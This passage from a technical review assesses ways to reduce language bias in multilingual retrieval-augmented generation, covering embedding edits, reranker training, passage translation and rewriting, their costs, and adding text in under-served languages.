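The method is very sensitive to which features it removes. The table shows average recall on Belebele when the researchers removed features active in at least a given share of a language's texts.

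| Features removed | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (original embeddings) | 49.6% |
| Active in 99.9% of texts | 62.8% |
| Active in 99.8% | 57.7% |
| Active in 99.7% | 46.2% |
| Active in 99.5% | 9.4% |

The best setting for one retriever could therefore ruin another's results. SHIFT is less risky and seems to work at least as well with multilingual-E5. For Hindi questions on Belebele, SHIFT raised nDCG from 0.534 to 0.808, while feature editing raised it from 0.384 to 0.448. The two tests used different sets of languages, so this comparison is approximate.

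Both methods have a weakness that doesn't show up in retrieval scores. In one example from Jang and colleagues, an English query first returned one correct English passage and four irrelevant ones. After the correction, all five were correct, but they were the same paragraph about animals, repeated in Chinese, English, French, Indonesian and Portuguese. The other four would give an answering model no new information. The Chinese version also ranked above the English one, which doesn't help an English reader who wants to check the source.

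Neither study measured answer quality, so we don't know how much the improvement in retrieval would improve the answers users get. The corrections could be very useful in a collection where each fact appears in only one language, such as the UAE test collection. They would probably help less with Wikipedia searches using BGE-M3, where they barely change the results.

### Training a reranker on useful passages

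Wang and colleagues designed LAURA to correct the reranker, which selects the passages the answering model reads. They retrieved 100 passages for each of a set of MKQA questions outside the test set. They grouped the passages by language, kept up to five per group, and had four models answer from each group. They kept the groups that produced the best answers, then tested each passage in those groups on its own. They labeled a passage useful if answers based on it averaged at least 0.8 out of 1, and trained the reranker to rank useful passages above the rest.

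With two rerankers and two answering models, the average score rose from 46.9 to 48.4. The gains differed greatly by language:

- Portuguese, Finnish, French, Spanish and Italian gained 2.4 to 2.8 points.
- German gained 1.8, and English and Arabic 1.2 each.
- Russian, Thai, Japanese and Chinese gained 0.5 to 0.7.
- Korean lost 0.2.

The seven languages written in the Latin alphabet gained 2.3 points on average, and the other six gained 0.6. LAURA therefore slightly widened the gap between the languages with the best and worst scores.

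Wang and colleagues report statistically significant gains in ten languages and say their conclusions hold after correcting for testing many languages at once. With 13 tests, that correction requires a p-value below about 0.004. Thai (0.012) and Russian (0.046) don't meet that threshold, so the gains remain significant in eight languages.

The choice of training passages may explain the pattern. Answers are scored by character matching and must reach 0.8, so a useful passage for a Russian question could miss the threshold because the model spelled a name differently. The method also doesn't check whether the models could have answered without the passage. If they can already answer who wrote *Hamlet*, a passage about Danish castles can count as useful.

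It is also doubtful that LAURA improves answers by reducing language preference. The Qwen3 reranker's mix of languages barely changed (entropy rose from 2.13 to 2.14), but answers based on its passages improved by about 2 points. The BGE reranker's mix became much more even (2.03 to 2.27), yet its answers improved by only 1 point. Training the BGE reranker with the language-balancing step alone lowered the Llama score from 48.9 to 48.7. The gain came only after individual passages were also selected by usefulness.

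LAURA adds no delay once training is finished, but the preparation takes a lot of computation. With 13 languages, five passages per language and four models, a single training question could require 52 answers in the first step and 260 in the second. The final set had 18,360 questions.

### Translating or rewriting the passages

Other remedies change the passages after the search. CrossRAG translates them into English. DKM-RAG, by Park and Lee, translates them into the language of the question, then has a language model rewrite them using its own knowledge. QTT-RAG, from *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (Moon, Kim and Verma, 2025), leaves the translations unchanged but labels each one with quality scores.

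Park and colleagues compared all three methods with ordinary retrieval. The table shows how much each one changed the scores for English questions and the average score for the other seven languages.

| Answering model | Method | English questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | CrossRAG | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | DKM-RAG | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | QTT-RAG | +0.1 | +0.4 |
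| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CrossRAG | +5.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DKM-RAG | +6.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | QTT-RAG | +7.1 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CrossRAG | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DKM-RAG | +7.1 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | QTT-RAG | +7.5 | +4.6 |

CrossRAG's 6-point gain with DeepSeek may not come from translation. Scores on English questions rose by 7 points, even though those questions retrieved passages from the English Wikipedia and CrossRAG had nothing to translate. Something else must have changed between the two runs, perhaps the prompt, and that change could account for the whole gain in the other languages.

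Another problem with DKM-RAG is that its rewriting step can add facts that no retrieved passage contains. If the search for the pistachio question finds only recipes, the rewriting model could still write a Korean passage naming Iran from its training data. The answer would then appear to come from a source, but the user would have no page to check. Moon and colleagues also warn that such rewriting distorts facts.

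This makes good DKM-RAG scores hard to interpret. In Park and Lee's tests, four answering models scored almost the same on Korean questions once the passages were in Korean. The Korean passages may have removed a language barrier. But if one model rewrites the passages for all four, they may also be copying the same answer from the rewritten text. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing translation alone with translation plus rewriting, and by counting how often the answer appears only in the rewritten text.

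A stronger answering model may also remove much of the benefit. The four smaller models gained 9 to 22 points on Korean questions when their passages were in Korean, but Qwen3-235B scored slightly lower with DKM-RAG (39.5) than without it (40.1). Much of the smaller models' gain probably came from replying in English less often, which clearer instructions can also achieve.

Most of these remedies correct only one stage of the process. *Breaking Language Preference in Multilingual RAG via Language-Controllable Retrieval and Language-Agnostic Reasoning* (Huo, Feng and colleagues) addresses both the search and the answering model's use of the passages. Even a balanced list of passages can produce a biased answer if the model relies mainly on the English ones.

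### Comparing the costs

Park and colleagues' timings are a poor guide to the delay users would notice. With Qwen3-235B, DELTA took 1.13 seconds per question and ordinary retrieval took 1.38, even though DELTA needs extra language-model calls before it can search. The paper describes the measurement as end-to-end time in one place and as generation time in others. DKM-RAG took 0.6 seconds for Korean and 8.4 for Thai, a difference that translation alone can hardly explain. All the models ran through an online service, so server traffic may have affected the results.

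Counting the text that each method translates gives a better idea of the cost. In the earlier pricing example, an Odia question with English passages and an Odia answer cost 1,800 units, where one unit is the price of an input token. The same assumptions give these totals if a similarly priced language model does the translation:

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 100 + 700 + 4×250 | 1,800 |
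| Question into English | (100 + 4×20) + (20 + 700 + 4×250) | 1,900 |
| Passages into Odia | (700 + 4×3,500) + (100 + 3,500 + 4×250) | 19,300 |

Translating the question adds about 6% to the cost, while translating the passages makes the task almost 11 times as expensive. DKM-RAG's rewriting would roughly double that total if the rewritten passages were as long as the translations. A specialised translation model could be much cheaper. Translating Odia passages into English also costs less than translating English passages into Odia, because English takes fewer tokens.

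Correcting embeddings takes far less computation per question. The 13 Wikipedia editions in these studies contain about 132 million passages. At the speeds reported in *LANGSAE EDITING*, editing all their embeddings would take about 1.6 hours, compared with 30 hours to recompute them from the text. Training the autoencoder took another 6 hours on eight graphics processors. SHIFT needs only a subtraction for each passage and, if all questions are in one language, adds no computation when a user searches.

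Translation quality matters most for the methods meant to help poorly supported languages. Amiraz and colleagues cite earlier research in which translating everything into English stopped working well when the translator was a medium-sized language model. An error in the question can also do more harm than an error in a passage, because a mistranslated Wolof name may make the whole search fail, while one badly translated passage still leaves four others. None of the languages in the table of pivoting scores is as poorly supported as Wolof.

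Quotas, SHIFT and feature editing avoid translating anything for the user, but they need a language label for every passage. Jang and colleagues tested SHIFT with automatic labels from FastText, a widely used program. The labels were right for 99.4% of the Belebele passages but only 50.2% of the documents in the Chinese and Russian collection, where most of SHIFT's gain disappeared. Text in small languages is also easy to mislabel. Google's Yiddish data, for example, contains Hebrew pages.

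### Adding text in under-served languages

Writing and digitising more text is the only remedy that adds new information, because a better retriever can't find a fact that nobody has published. However, none of these studies added documents to a collection and compared the answers before and after.

The test with UAE laws gives a rough estimate of how much adding a missing document might help. When BGE-M3 found no passage with the answer, the system got about 10% of the questions right, which is similar to what would happen if the document didn't exist. When the answer was in an Arabic document, the system got 67% of Arabic questions and 30% of English ones right. Adding a missing Arabic document might therefore improve accuracy on the questions it answers by about 57 points for those asked in Arabic and 20 for those asked in English. The true effect could be smaller, because questions the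 search fails on may also be harder in other ways.

The tests with XOR-TyDi QA questions support the same conclusion. For speakers' own questions in five languages, the local Wikipedia was a better source than the English one, despite having much less text. But a larger collection doesn't help every model equally. In the tests by Park and colleagues, retrieval from the English and Thai Wikipedias raised Qwen3-235B's score on Thai questions by 11.5 points but DeepSeek-V3.1's by only 2.1.

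The tests with Wolof health claims showed that more text can't compensate for a model that processes a language poorly, so Wolof speakers need better models as well as more documents.

The text has to contain new information, so machine-translating English articles, the easiest way to produce text, won't work. People have to write up or digitise local facts, but the Yoruba Wikipedia, for example, has only about 70 active users. Publishing existing local material, such as laws, health guidelines and newspaper archives, may be faster than waiting for volunteers to write new articles.

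MKQA would not measure much of the benefit, because its questions came from English speakers and its gold labels from English pages. For a better test, researchers could collect questions from Yoruba speakers and add a random half of a set of new Yoruba documents to the collection. They could then compare the answers to questions about the added documents with the answers to questions about the withheld ones.
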